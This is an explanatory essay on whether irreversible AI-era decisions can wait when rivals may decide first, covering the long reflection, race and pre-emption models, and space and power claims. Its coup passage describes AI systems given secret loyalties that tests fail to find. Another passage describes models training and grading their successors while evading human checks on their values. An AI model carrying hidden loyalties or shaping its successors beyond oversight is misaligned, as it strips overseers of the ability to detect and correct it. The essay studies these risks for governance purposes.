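# Whether Foundational Decisions Can Wait When a Rival May Decide First

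## The question and the two answers to it

Advanced AI may soon force a few companies and governments to decide which values govern the most capable systems, who owns the resources that new technology makes available, and who holds power. Later generations could not easily undo these decisions. People who study them disagree about when to make them. Some fear that whoever delays will leave the decision to a less careful rival. Others think rivals can agree to delay together, or that someone can compel them to delay.

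Suppose an AI developer, A, has nearly finished a system far more capable than anything on the market and has to choose which values to train into it. A's leaders expect the system and its successors to advise governments and run much of the economy, so they would like three years of public debate first. A competitor, B, is six months behind, and its executives plan to choose their system's values among themselves in a few weeks. If A waits and B does not, B's system will have been in wide use for two and a half years when A's debate ends.

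AI developers already face part of this case. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced *Claude's Constitution*. It is an AI constitution, a developer's written statement of the values and rules that it trains its AI system to follow. The company calls its decision to build a technology that it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused developers in the lead than leave that position to others. Anthropic concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. It also promises to keep revising the text, so the choice is provisional, at least formally. Anthropic could not have left the model's values undecided, because a company that trains a model shapes its character whether it means to or not. A developer could fully defer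 the decision only by not building the system or not releasing it.

A foundational decision is a choice that shapes many later choices and is hard or impossible to reverse. A's choice of values is foundational if later systems inherit them, and much less so if A can retrain the system next year. Deferral means deliberately leaving such a decision open until people know more or more people can take part. The lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability, here six months. First-mover advantage is what an actor gains by deciding or building before its rivals, which may be a few customers or, in some domains, lasting control. Mutual restraint means that each rival holds back from something it could do alone, as A and B would if both kept their systems off the market until the debate was over. Pre-emption means acting earlier than one would like because a rival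 might otherwise act first, as A would if it dropped the debate and picked its values this month because of B.

### Why anyone would want to wait

The usual reason to put off a decision is the option value of waiting, the expected gain from deciding later with better information. William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher, both at the research organisation Forethought, expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI will leave people little time to think just when they face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

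The argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On trends up to early 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability fell about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grew about 2.5 times. Multiplied together, those trends let the number of AI "researchers" grow about 25-fold a year. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little to research. Once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers, total effort starts to grow at closer to the AI rate, and technology advances faster. The forecast is an extrapolation that depends on the trends lasting until then. It is also a forecast of uneven progress, with mathematics and computer science advancing much faster than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

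Human deliberation would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Alternatively, the century keeps its real length, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It would be bad to be stuck with a decision about the values of AI systems made under such conditions.

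MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the view that humanity need only solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and can leave the remaining problems to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept this for some problems, but it does not follow that everything should wait. They see limited value in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster, and in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

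They reject it for problems that would arise before superintelligence could help. A group that used moderately capable AI to seize a country would control any superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. They also reject it where the chance to act ends early. States are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, treaties take years to negotiate, and the people who will hold office when superintelligence arrives may take office well before then.

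One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples shows that putting off a foundational decision can require an early decision of another kind. They suggest an international agreement that nobody sends settling probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without wide approval. This would leave the question of how to share out and govern other star systems to people with more time and better advice, but somebody has to negotiate the agreement before the first probe leaves.

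### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for deferral is the "long reflection". *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea. In one, the Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, defines it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. Humanity would do this before making any irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to spread to the stars.

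MacAskill's argument for waiting, in the interviews that MichaelA quotes, starts from past moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery. People today probably hold some views that their descendants will find just as appalling, and a civilisation that settles the galaxy with those views will spread its mistakes. MacAskill therefore wants humanity first to bring the risk of extinction close to zero, and then to keep as many options open as possible while it thinks. He would let AI systems supply arguments but leave the judgement to people, at least at first. He says it would be reckless to tell a superintelligent system to work out what is right and then do it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he still argued that locking in today's best guesses risks locking in errors that nobody can yet see.

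Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made the idea part of a larger plan. As *What is existential security* quotes it, the plan is for humanity to first bring existential risk down and keep it low, then reflect, and only then try to achieve its potential. One drawback of delay is that the universe is expanding, so some galaxies pass out of reach every year. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) estimates this loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, ten thousand years of reflection would lose about two millionths of what humanity could otherwise reach. By that measure alone, waiting loses very little as long as nobody else acts in the meantime.

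People alive now have more to lose from waiting. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) mentions a reason for haste that she has heard in conversation: a slightly later utopia is fine for future generations, but people alive now might die just before it arrives.

Critics have mostly objected to the proposed order of events. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* records the objection that nobody could remove nearly all existential risk without first making large, irreversible decisions, for instance about global governance or space. The essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* makes the same objection and adds that by the time a society is safe from extinction, it might already be locked into something dreadful. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, questions how much the option value is worth. He argues that if careful and modest altruists end up in charge,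 most bad futures have already been ruled out, and that the futures to worry about are those in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get to decide.

Gloor's objection is relevant to A and B because A's three years of debate are worth having only if A or the public can still make the decision afterward.

### The argument against delay

Grace reports a version of the argument that the blogger Scott Alexander had set out. If people worried about AI safety try to slow development, they will mostly slow it in the United States, and the competence and values of people elsewhere will then decide how things turn out. Criticism of AI companies works the same way, since it discourages the careful ones most. The argument has four premises:

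1. A rival can make the foundational decision soon.
2. The rival's choice would be worse than the careful actor's.
3. Whoever makes the choice, it will last.
4. Delay by the careful actor does not slow the rival.

The careful actor cannot keep the decision open by waiting, because a rival may decide first. It can only choose who decides, and it should decide now, based on its best current guess.

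The argument depends on all of these conditions. If B were ten years behind, A could hold its debate with time to spare. If the public could later overturn B's choice, that choice would do some harm, but the debate would still count. If B's choice would be only slightly worse, preventing it may not justify giving up three years of learning.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer some support for the claim that the rival's choice would be worse. They argue that when a technology brings growth but is also dangerous, competition favors the countries or companies most willing to take shortcuts. But they also expect conscientious competitors to lower their standards to keep up, so a developer that races to keep a careless rival from deciding may itself have become careless by the time it wins. (Racing here means developing as fast as possible, while pacing means holding development to the speed at which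 safety work keeps up.) The argument therefore has an unstated fifth premise, that the careful actor's hurried choice would still be good enough to justify the risks of hurrying.

### The reply

Those who think delay possible answer with an argument about what rivals can do together:

1. The rivals share the danger, so each would prefer that all of them wait to a race among them.
2. Each can observe whether the others are holding back.
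3. The others can answer a defector quickly and firmly enough that defection does not pay.

The rivals can agree to wait, or a strong enough group can enforce waiting. Either way, a rival that waits does not leave the decision to another.

Defection means breaking mutual restraint, openly or in secret. The reply is mainly to the claim that one actor's delay does not slow the other. That claim is plausible when A waits unconditionally, but much less plausible when A offers to wait only if B does too, and A can tell if B cheats.

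The more the rivals share the danger, the less they need to observe and respond to each other. Grace gives the example that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, without a treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat it. Similarly, if a dangerous AI system would very probably ruin the people who built it, understanding this would be enough for them to leave it alone. She also points out that countries barely pursue some technologies that would be valuable to their users, such as human cloning, apparently without any explicit agreement. She counts shared norms among laboratories, public disapproval and funders' choices as forms of coordination, along with treaties.

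If B's system is perfectly safe for B but carries values that everyone else dislikes, B has much to gain by going first, and any danger falls on other people. The reply is therefore strongest for decisions that could go wrong for everybody and weakest for decisions about who gets what.

MacAskill and Moorhouse nonetheless think rivals could agree even on how to divide the gains, if they do so early. As long as neither the United States nor China knows which of them will reach superintelligence first, each may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that safety rules in only one country could favour the countries that ignore them, and they admit that a promise to share is very hard to make credible.

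### What would settle the disagreement

Nearly all these premises are empirical. Formal models can show which conclusion follows from which assumptions about leads, payoffs and secrecy, but not that the assumptions hold. Experiments and exercises put people in simplified races and record what they do, though a volunteer playing for small stakes is in a very different position from a head of government.

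Estimating how soon a rival could decide requires measuring the gap between competing developers' best systems, those developers' access to chips, and what governments know of each other's programmes. Past cases in which a front-runner misjudged its lead are also relevant, because actors respond to the lead they believe they have.

Whether the rival's choice would be worse is only partly a factual question. The rival's published rules and safety record are evidence of what it would do, and surveys can show whose values it shares. But judging the result worse requires a moral standard, and B's executives may apply theirs to A and reach the opposite verdict. Both sides rush their decisions when each accepts the argument against delay and sees the other as the careless rival.

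History is most useful for judging whether early choices last. States and rulers have claimed continents and seabeds before they could use them, and we can study which claims survived and why. AI also raises the technical question of whether developers can still change a system's values once it is widely used and other systems have learned from it.

Companies and states that slowed down alone provide evidence of how one actor's delay affects another. A follower that learns from the leader's published research may slow down when the leader stops publishing, while a follower with its own programme may see an opportunity and speed up.

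The reply involves two questions about shared danger, and they can have different answers. The first is whether the danger would fall on the actor that moves first, which technical research addresses. The second is whether that actor believes it would, which decision-makers' statements and conduct address.

Evidence on observation and response comes from arms control and other agreements, including those whose members cheated for years, and from engineering work on verification. Verification means checking by inspection, monitoring or technical means that a party is keeping an agreement. The key measure is the detection lag, the time between a defection and its discovery by the other parties. Suppose A and B agree to wait, but B secretly resumes work that it needs six months to finish. If inspectors notice after two months, A and its allies have four months to respond. If inspectors notice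 after nine months, B has already released its system and the agreement has failed, however severe the penalty it specified.

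## What deciding first could gain

The argument against delay assumes that B gains something by deciding before A, and that A cannot later undo that gain. What B would gain, and how long the gain would last, depends on whether B is writing the values of an AI system, claiming resources in space or taking power over other people.

### Writing the values of AI systems

Anthropic has already published a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and whose instructions they should put first in a conflict. Each document covers only its own company's models. If B publishes a constitution, A can still train its system on a different one, and customers can choose between them. B's constitution would settle little beyond B's own products unless its values reached other systems.

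Widespread use of one assistant might give later developers a commercial reason to imitate it. People who consult it every day may come to expect its way of handling moral questions, and businesses may build products that rely on what it permits and refuses. A rival can also copy a model's behaviour by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) mention accusations that a competitor has done this through ordinary customer access. They discuss copying because it erodes a leader's advantage, but the copy might also take on some of the leader's values along with its skills, though the copier could then try to train those values out.

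Values might also pass from a model to the successors it helps to train. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write training material for later versions of Claude. If B's model wrote many of the training examples for its successor and also graded the successor's answers, any slant in its values could carry over. If each generation did more of this work with less human checking, B's staff might eventually struggle to change those values, because the tools they used to inspect a new model would share the slant.

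There is little evidence that the values chosen first would last. Anthropic's account describes a training method, but it doesn't establish whether values persist through several generations of models without anyone intending it, or whether they survive a determined attempt to replace them. For now, a developer's staff can rewrite the document that describes a model's values and train the next model on the new version.

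In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes a case in which the first choice would be much harder to undo. Suppose AI systems speed up AI research so much that one project reaches superintelligence well before anyone else. The project has to decide whether its system will obey a chain of command or a constitution. The most obvious arrangement lets the project's governing board amend the constitution and decide what it means where it is unclear. If the system's labour soon makes up nearly the whole economy, the board becomes something like a world government. The constitution would then last mainly because nobody outside the board could overrule it, rather than because it was published early.

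MacAskill proposes giving an expiry date to decisions that people are not yet wise enough to make. A law or institution would lapse unless somebody reauthorised it after, say, 20 years, or after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation, since much could happen in a few years of fast progress. His precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began under interim agreements, opened negotiations for permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. He thinks the temporary terms helped win over countries other than the United States. An AI constitution with an expiry date might likewise give rivals less reason to hurry, if somebody could make the board honour the date.

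### Claiming resources in space

MacAskill gives two reasons for delaying large-scale use of space. The first is that the Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and a country or company that captured even a small part of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting them, which would turn a temporary technical lead into a permanent material advantage. The second is that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie beyond the Solar System, so the way people first divide them could shape the future for a very long time.

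He therefore wants states to restrict claims before anyone can make large ones. They could ban some uses, require multilateral approval or simply establish norms. The rules could take effect only at an agreed trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of Earth's. The United States takes a permissive view of private extraction, and it is unclear which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty.

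The Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* explains how a small head start could grow in a race to build a Dyson swarm, a large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A first mover mines asteroids, builds collectors from the material and uses their power to mine more. In an earlier construction plan on which the post draws, 99 per cent of the material arrives in the last four years of a 31-year project, so whoever reaches that stage first pulls far ahead. The post estimates that the first mover's collector area would grow about 80-fold in four years once the feedback began. A rival that noticed only then would have to spend about 80 times the original investment to catch up, for instance $40 billion against $500 million. The first mover might also pass its project off as ordinary asteroid mining, but the post gives this only about a 20 per cent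 chance of working, and then not for long.

These figures are weak support for a race. The post's author expects construction to start between 2035 and 2060 and to take between 20 and 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion. One commenter replies that machines able to copy themselves in space could do the same on Earth, so everybody who had them would already be expanding as fast as possible and nobody would let a competitor get a year ahead. Another points out that most of the necessary technology does not exist, and that developing it quickly would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. A third suspects that growth on Earth would produce a winner before space mattered.

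A lead in launching rockets is much nearer. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that's not a problem* (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus, in which the company says it has launched more than 80 per cent of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* outlined a conversation between Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, which covered why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of world launch capacity once Starship, its large new rocket, is flying. Early arrivals would get scarce orbital slots and more chances to improve their designs, and could build with material not launched from Earth.

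Launching more than other countries does not stop them from launching. Parrack and Davidson considered whether the United States could block its rivals' launches. Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, would include interceptors in orbit, and a weapon that can hit a rising missile could in principle hit a rising rocket. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking American systems, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

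Another way to shut rivals out would be to settle beyond Earth first and then fill the orbits below with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the effect with a simple formula:

expected fatal collisions = n × σ × v × T

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ the area the rocket presents to them, v their speed relative to the rocket and T the time it spends among them. A rocket on its way out faces much less risk than a satellite because its T is much smaller. It crosses the crowded zone in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. At present the formula gives about 0.0000005, or one lost rocket in two million launches. If collisions between satellites set off a cascade that made the zone 500,000 times as dangerous, the formula would give 0.25 expected collisions per rocket. About 78 per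 cent of rockets would get through, so delivering the same cargo would take about 28 per cent more launches.

Deliberate pollution could be worse, since about a million tons of debris, of the most harmful sizes and at the most harmful altitudes, would make launches with present rockets unfeasible. But all the objects now in orbit weigh nearly 15,000 tons, and better shielding would raise the amount of debris needed. Small fragments also soon fall back to Earth, so the polluter would have to keep replacing them. It could hardly launch thousands of tons quickly or in secret, and the debris would destroy its own satellites as well as everyone else's. *Could space debris block access to outer space* calls deliberate debris "much less of a big deal" than it had seemed before the investigation. A leader in space would therefore have a head start, but rivals could watch and contest it, and the leader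 could not easily block their access.

### Taking power

The case for racing to powerful AI rests on the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Its supporters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field, to do most or all of the work people do now. Large numbers of these systems would speed up research and economic growth, and the state that controlled them would turn its wealth and technology into military superiority. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that an AI-equipped state could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. Domination would last because the losers could no longer threaten anything the winner valued.

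Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI would get this far. Dominating a rival may take a lead of many steps, whereas racers seem to imagine a level of capability at which one step is enough. A leader at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would delay their manufacture however good the designs were.

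A wide gap would be hard to open and keep. Each improvement at the frontier may cost more than the last, while followers can learn from the leader's models. States can also steal a model. On a five-level security scale, where the highest level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three in 2025. A state that expected to be subjugated could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, adds that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

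A runaway acceleration of AI research could give one state a wide lead before its rivals reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the faster this happened, the more likely the leading state would be to lose control of its own AI systems, and then it couldn't use them to dominate anyone. They admit that none of this is conclusive. For example, AI might make companies much better at preventing theft, and nobody knows how far a government would go to stop a rival.

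To show how their doubts change the decision, they then assign payoffs to two actors who can each race or hold back. The table gives one actor's payoffs, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above.

| Assumptions | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race between the two is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
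| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the dangers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In the third row, racing and holding back are equally good against a rival who holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing no longer dominates. That is strictly correct, but racing is still better against a rival who races, so an actor with any doubt that the rival will hold back would race.

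Only the last row changes the advice. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 5p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better when p is above one third. The exact threshold means little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to count. But the calculation shows that their doubts about domination are not enough to support their conclusion. Cooperation must also be worth more than winning alone, and the actor must have some confidence that its rival will hold back.

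The table also assumes that losing to a rival is worse than both sides racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction might well be worse than a rival's domination. If so, holding back could be right even against a rival certain to race. They leave that question open, partly because they think no rival is certain to race. An actor that races gives its rival a reason to do the same.

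A small group might also use AI to take over its own country. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought study by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that MacAskill summarises, identifies three dangers. A leader could have AI systems built to obey him instead of the institutions they serve. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that tests fail to find. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design. Someone who seizes power today still needs soldiers to follow orders and workers to keep the economy running. If machines could do both jobs, soldiers and workers would lose the means to resist, and the new regime could last.

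The reasons for doubting world domination apply less well to a coup. Plotters need an advantage over their own country's courts, army and public, and a foreign power with equally good AI does not take that advantage away, so the obstacles have to be domestic. Forethought lists several, including AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups, security rules that limit even senior executives' access, military AI from more than one supplier, and oversight by several branches of government. A race against a foreign rival could weaken these protections. A government that gathers its best AI into a single secret project to win the race also reduces the number of people plotters would have to win over or deceive.

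### Where the incentive is strongest

States have the strongest incentive to move first on decisions about power. A state that dominated all others could also choose the values of their AI systems and decide who may use space, so any state that feared this would have a reason to act first. Doubts about whether AGI would bring domination restrain only the governments that share them, but they matter to a government weighing a small chance of domination against the dangers of a race.

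Space comes second. An early start could in theory be worth an enormous amount, but the largest gains are decades away, depend on machines that nobody has built and would be open to challenge for much of that time. Companies and governments will compete for launch capacity anyway, for commercial and military reasons. MacAskill suspects that officials ignore proposals for governing large-scale expansion because they think such expansion is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. The same belief makes it easy to promise restraint now, but that will become harder if a claim starts to look profitable.

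The incentive to decide first is weakest for AI constitutions, as long as several developers compete and can retrain their models, because a developer then loses little if a rival publishes first. That would change if one company's models were used to train most later systems, or if one company's lead grew large enough to give it power over the others. Falling far behind B in capability is therefore a greater risk to A than B publishing its constitution first.

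## Models in which waiting loses

Whether A should hold its debate depends partly on how likely B is to decide in the meantime. A simple calculation gives the likelihood above which waiting becomes a mistake. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of choosing the right values now and a 0.9 chance after the debate. A right choice is worth 100 and a wrong one 0, so deciding now is worth 60 on average and deciding later 90. B's choice is worth 20. If q is the probability that B decides first, waiting is worth

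90(1 − q) + 20q = 90 − 70q

This is more than 60 when q is below 3/7, or about 0.43, so A should hold the debate if it puts B's chance at 40 per cent and drop it at 50 per cent. The threshold depends on the other numbers. If B's choice were worth 50, A should wait whenever q is below 0.75. If the debate raised A's chance of being right only to 0.7, A should wait only when q is below 0.2.

So far whoever decides first decides for good, and hurrying costs nothing. Now let any early choice last only with probability s. If someone undoes it, the later choice, worth 90, replaces it. Let c be the cost of racing, such as the harm from skipped safety tests. Deciding now is then worth 90 − 30s − c, waiting is worth 90 − 70qs, and waiting is better when

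q < 3/7 + c/(70s)

With c = 7, the threshold is 0.53 if early choices always last (s = 1) and 0.63 if they last half the time (s = 0.5).

When c is zero, s does not affect the comparison, because a lower chance that early choices last reduces the harm from B's victory and from A's hurried mistake in the same proportion. At s = 0.5, the loss from B's victory falls from 70 to 35 and the loss from A's haste falls from 30 to 15, so the ratio of the second loss to the first is still 3/7. Doubt about whether early choices last therefore favours waiting only if racing itself causes a loss that A bears whether or not its choice survives.

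This assumes that both choices are equally likely to last. A careful developer might leave its decision open to revision while a careless one entrenches its own. If A's early choice had a 50% chance of lasting and B's were certain to last, the threshold with c at zero would fall to about 0.21, and A would have more reason to hurry.

The example also assumes that A will decide first if it races. If B would still decide first 30 per cent of the time, racing is worth only 48, and A should wait unless q is above 0.6. A therefore needs to know both how likely B is to decide first and how much racing would reduce that chance.

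### Waiting without a rival

With no rival and no racing cost, the option value of waiting in the example is 30, which is 90 minus 60. The standard treatment of the general idea is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book, Investment under Uncertainty. Suppose a firm can build a factory for 100 and will learn next year whether the factory is worth 150 or 70, with equal odds. Building now gains 10 on average. Waiting, and building only if the factory is worth 150, gains an average of 25, half of 50. If the two possible values were 190 and 30, building now would still gain 10, but waiting would gain 45.

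Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, even when acting now would be profitable. This holds only if the firm cannot get its money back once it builds, a year's delay brings useful information, and the chance to build will still be there. A rival could take away that chance by building first.

Waiting can also be worse than acting when there is no rival. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 with it. On these assumptions, launching immediately would increase their life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone.

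If safety research lowers that chance over time, a delay is often better, though usually of less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate to slow rate, because a short wait is enough if it improves very fast and waiting achieves little if it barely improves. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of these figures. He notes that counting them can justify far longer delays, the view behind the long reflection.

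### Rivals who can act first

Economists have used games of timing to study how a rival affects option value. In the standard case, two firms can each adopt a new technology whose costs fall or whose market grows. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) describes an initial period in which both firms do best to wait, followed by one in which the first to adopt earns more than the second and each may try to adopt first.

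Suppose a machine costs 50 in year 1 and 5 less each year until year 7, when it costs 20. The first firm to buy it earns 60 before that cost, and the second firm ends up with 20 after all costs. A firm with no rival would buy in year 7 and keep 40. A firm that expects a rival to buy in year 7 would rather buy in year 6 and keep 35. The rival would then prefer year 5, and so on back to year 3. The first buyer then keeps 20, the same as the second, so neither firm gains by buying earlier. Competition has cost the first buyer the extra 20 it would have kept by waiting until year 7.

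Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms the threat of pre-emption equalises the payoffs of the first and the second in this way. By the same logic, if A and B each think the other's choice is worth 20, each will prefer even its own immediate choice, worth 60, to coming second. Each will therefore keep shortening its debate until none is left, although each could have made a choice worth 90.

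The result arises because being first pays much more than being second and neither firm can commit to a date. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when the gain from pre-emption is small enough, both firms adopting late is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither would do better by changing its plan alone. In a winner-takes-all race that Helen Weeds modelled in 2002, both firms may also hold back if the technology is uncertain enough.

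### Shared catastrophe

A risk that threatens both rivals might seem to make them cautious. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, describes a race to AGI in which it does not. Let V be the value of AGI to whoever deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and D the loss that each side suffers if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

first mover: πV − (1 − π)D − I

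follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the same catastrophe as the first mover, so the term containing D cancels when a state compares the two positions, and the state prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. With V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 1,000, going first is worth −130 and following is worth −200. Both states would prefer that nobody deploy AGI, which is worth 0, but each would rather deploy first than follow. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region".

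The pressure to go first is greater when a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If the rival's system had a 0.6 chance of being safe, following would be worth −400, and the advantage of going first would rise from 70 to 270. Doubling D would then raise it to 470. The actors who fear catastrophe most and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to hurry, much as in the argument against delay. Both rivals may reason this way, though they cannot both be safer. Tan also infers that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to hold developers liable.

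The cancellation depends on the rival deploying at the same moment, and with at least as much danger, if the first state waits. The revised version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), explicitly assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This is the fourth premise of the argument against delay, that one side's waiting does not slow the other.

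Tan's own formula for safety shows how much depends on this premise. The probability that a system is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of learning. If some period of research makes a system 80 per cent safe, twice that period makes it 96 per cent safe. Two states that both waited would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 4 per cent, and D would greatly affect their decision.

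### Winning by taking fewer precautions

A developer may hurry by cutting its safety work without changing its planned release date. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

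A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that capability matters more to winning than skipping precautions does.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only added ε to its risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

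s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks, and disaster is likely only if every team is weak. If all teams know each other's capability, the best team always wins, but it has to cut safety until the second-best no longer wants to undercut it. Its safety level is then its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity (e = 1), a team with a lead of 0.3 runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

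Setting μ at 2 in the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues found that this always holds in their model, although knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when μ and enmity are both low. This challenges the view that rivals can wait together if they can observe each other, but the teams in the model choose only how careful to be and cannot make agreements. They therefore never use information about a rival to check whether it is keeping one.

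The danger of full information also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) replaces this assumption with a probability of winning that rises with the gap in scores, at a rate called decisiveness. In the paper's formula, a lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and a 99.8 per cent chance at 20.

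When decisiveness is low, luck matters so much that cutting safety gains little, and the race is safe whatever the rivals know. As decisiveness rises, the race is at first most dangerous when states know only their own capability, because a state may wrongly believe it is behind. Public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous only when decisiveness is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

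If the loser can also cause a disaster in the model, a weaker state has some reason to be more careful, because its precautions matter even if it loses. But each state also gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and relies more on the other's. The second effect is stronger, so the race becomes more dangerous.

### The laggard's gamble

If A slows down, B may catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, gives conditions under which this makes the race less dangerous. In their model, two states compete for a technology that could harm both, and each can deploy it before learning how to reduce its risks. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. When they are very hostile and the laggard is closer behind, it cuts corners to gamble on winning,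 and the risk to both states falls if it catches up.

Suppose, for illustration, that the laggard values its own victory at 100, the leader's victory at 20 and catastrophe at 0. If it waits until it understands the technology, it has a 10 per cent chance of winning, for an average of 28. If it deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, for an average of 40, so it deploys. If it valued the leader's victory at 70, it would wait, because waiting would average 73 and deploying now 65. It would also wait if deploying now gave it almost no chance of winning, since that would only add a risk of catastrophe.

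The result holds only if the laggard can win from behind with a technology it does not yet understand. The result also means that A cannot judge a slowdown by the remaining gap alone. Letting B catch up could reduce the danger if B is hostile and already close enough to gamble, but could increase it if B would otherwise have waited.

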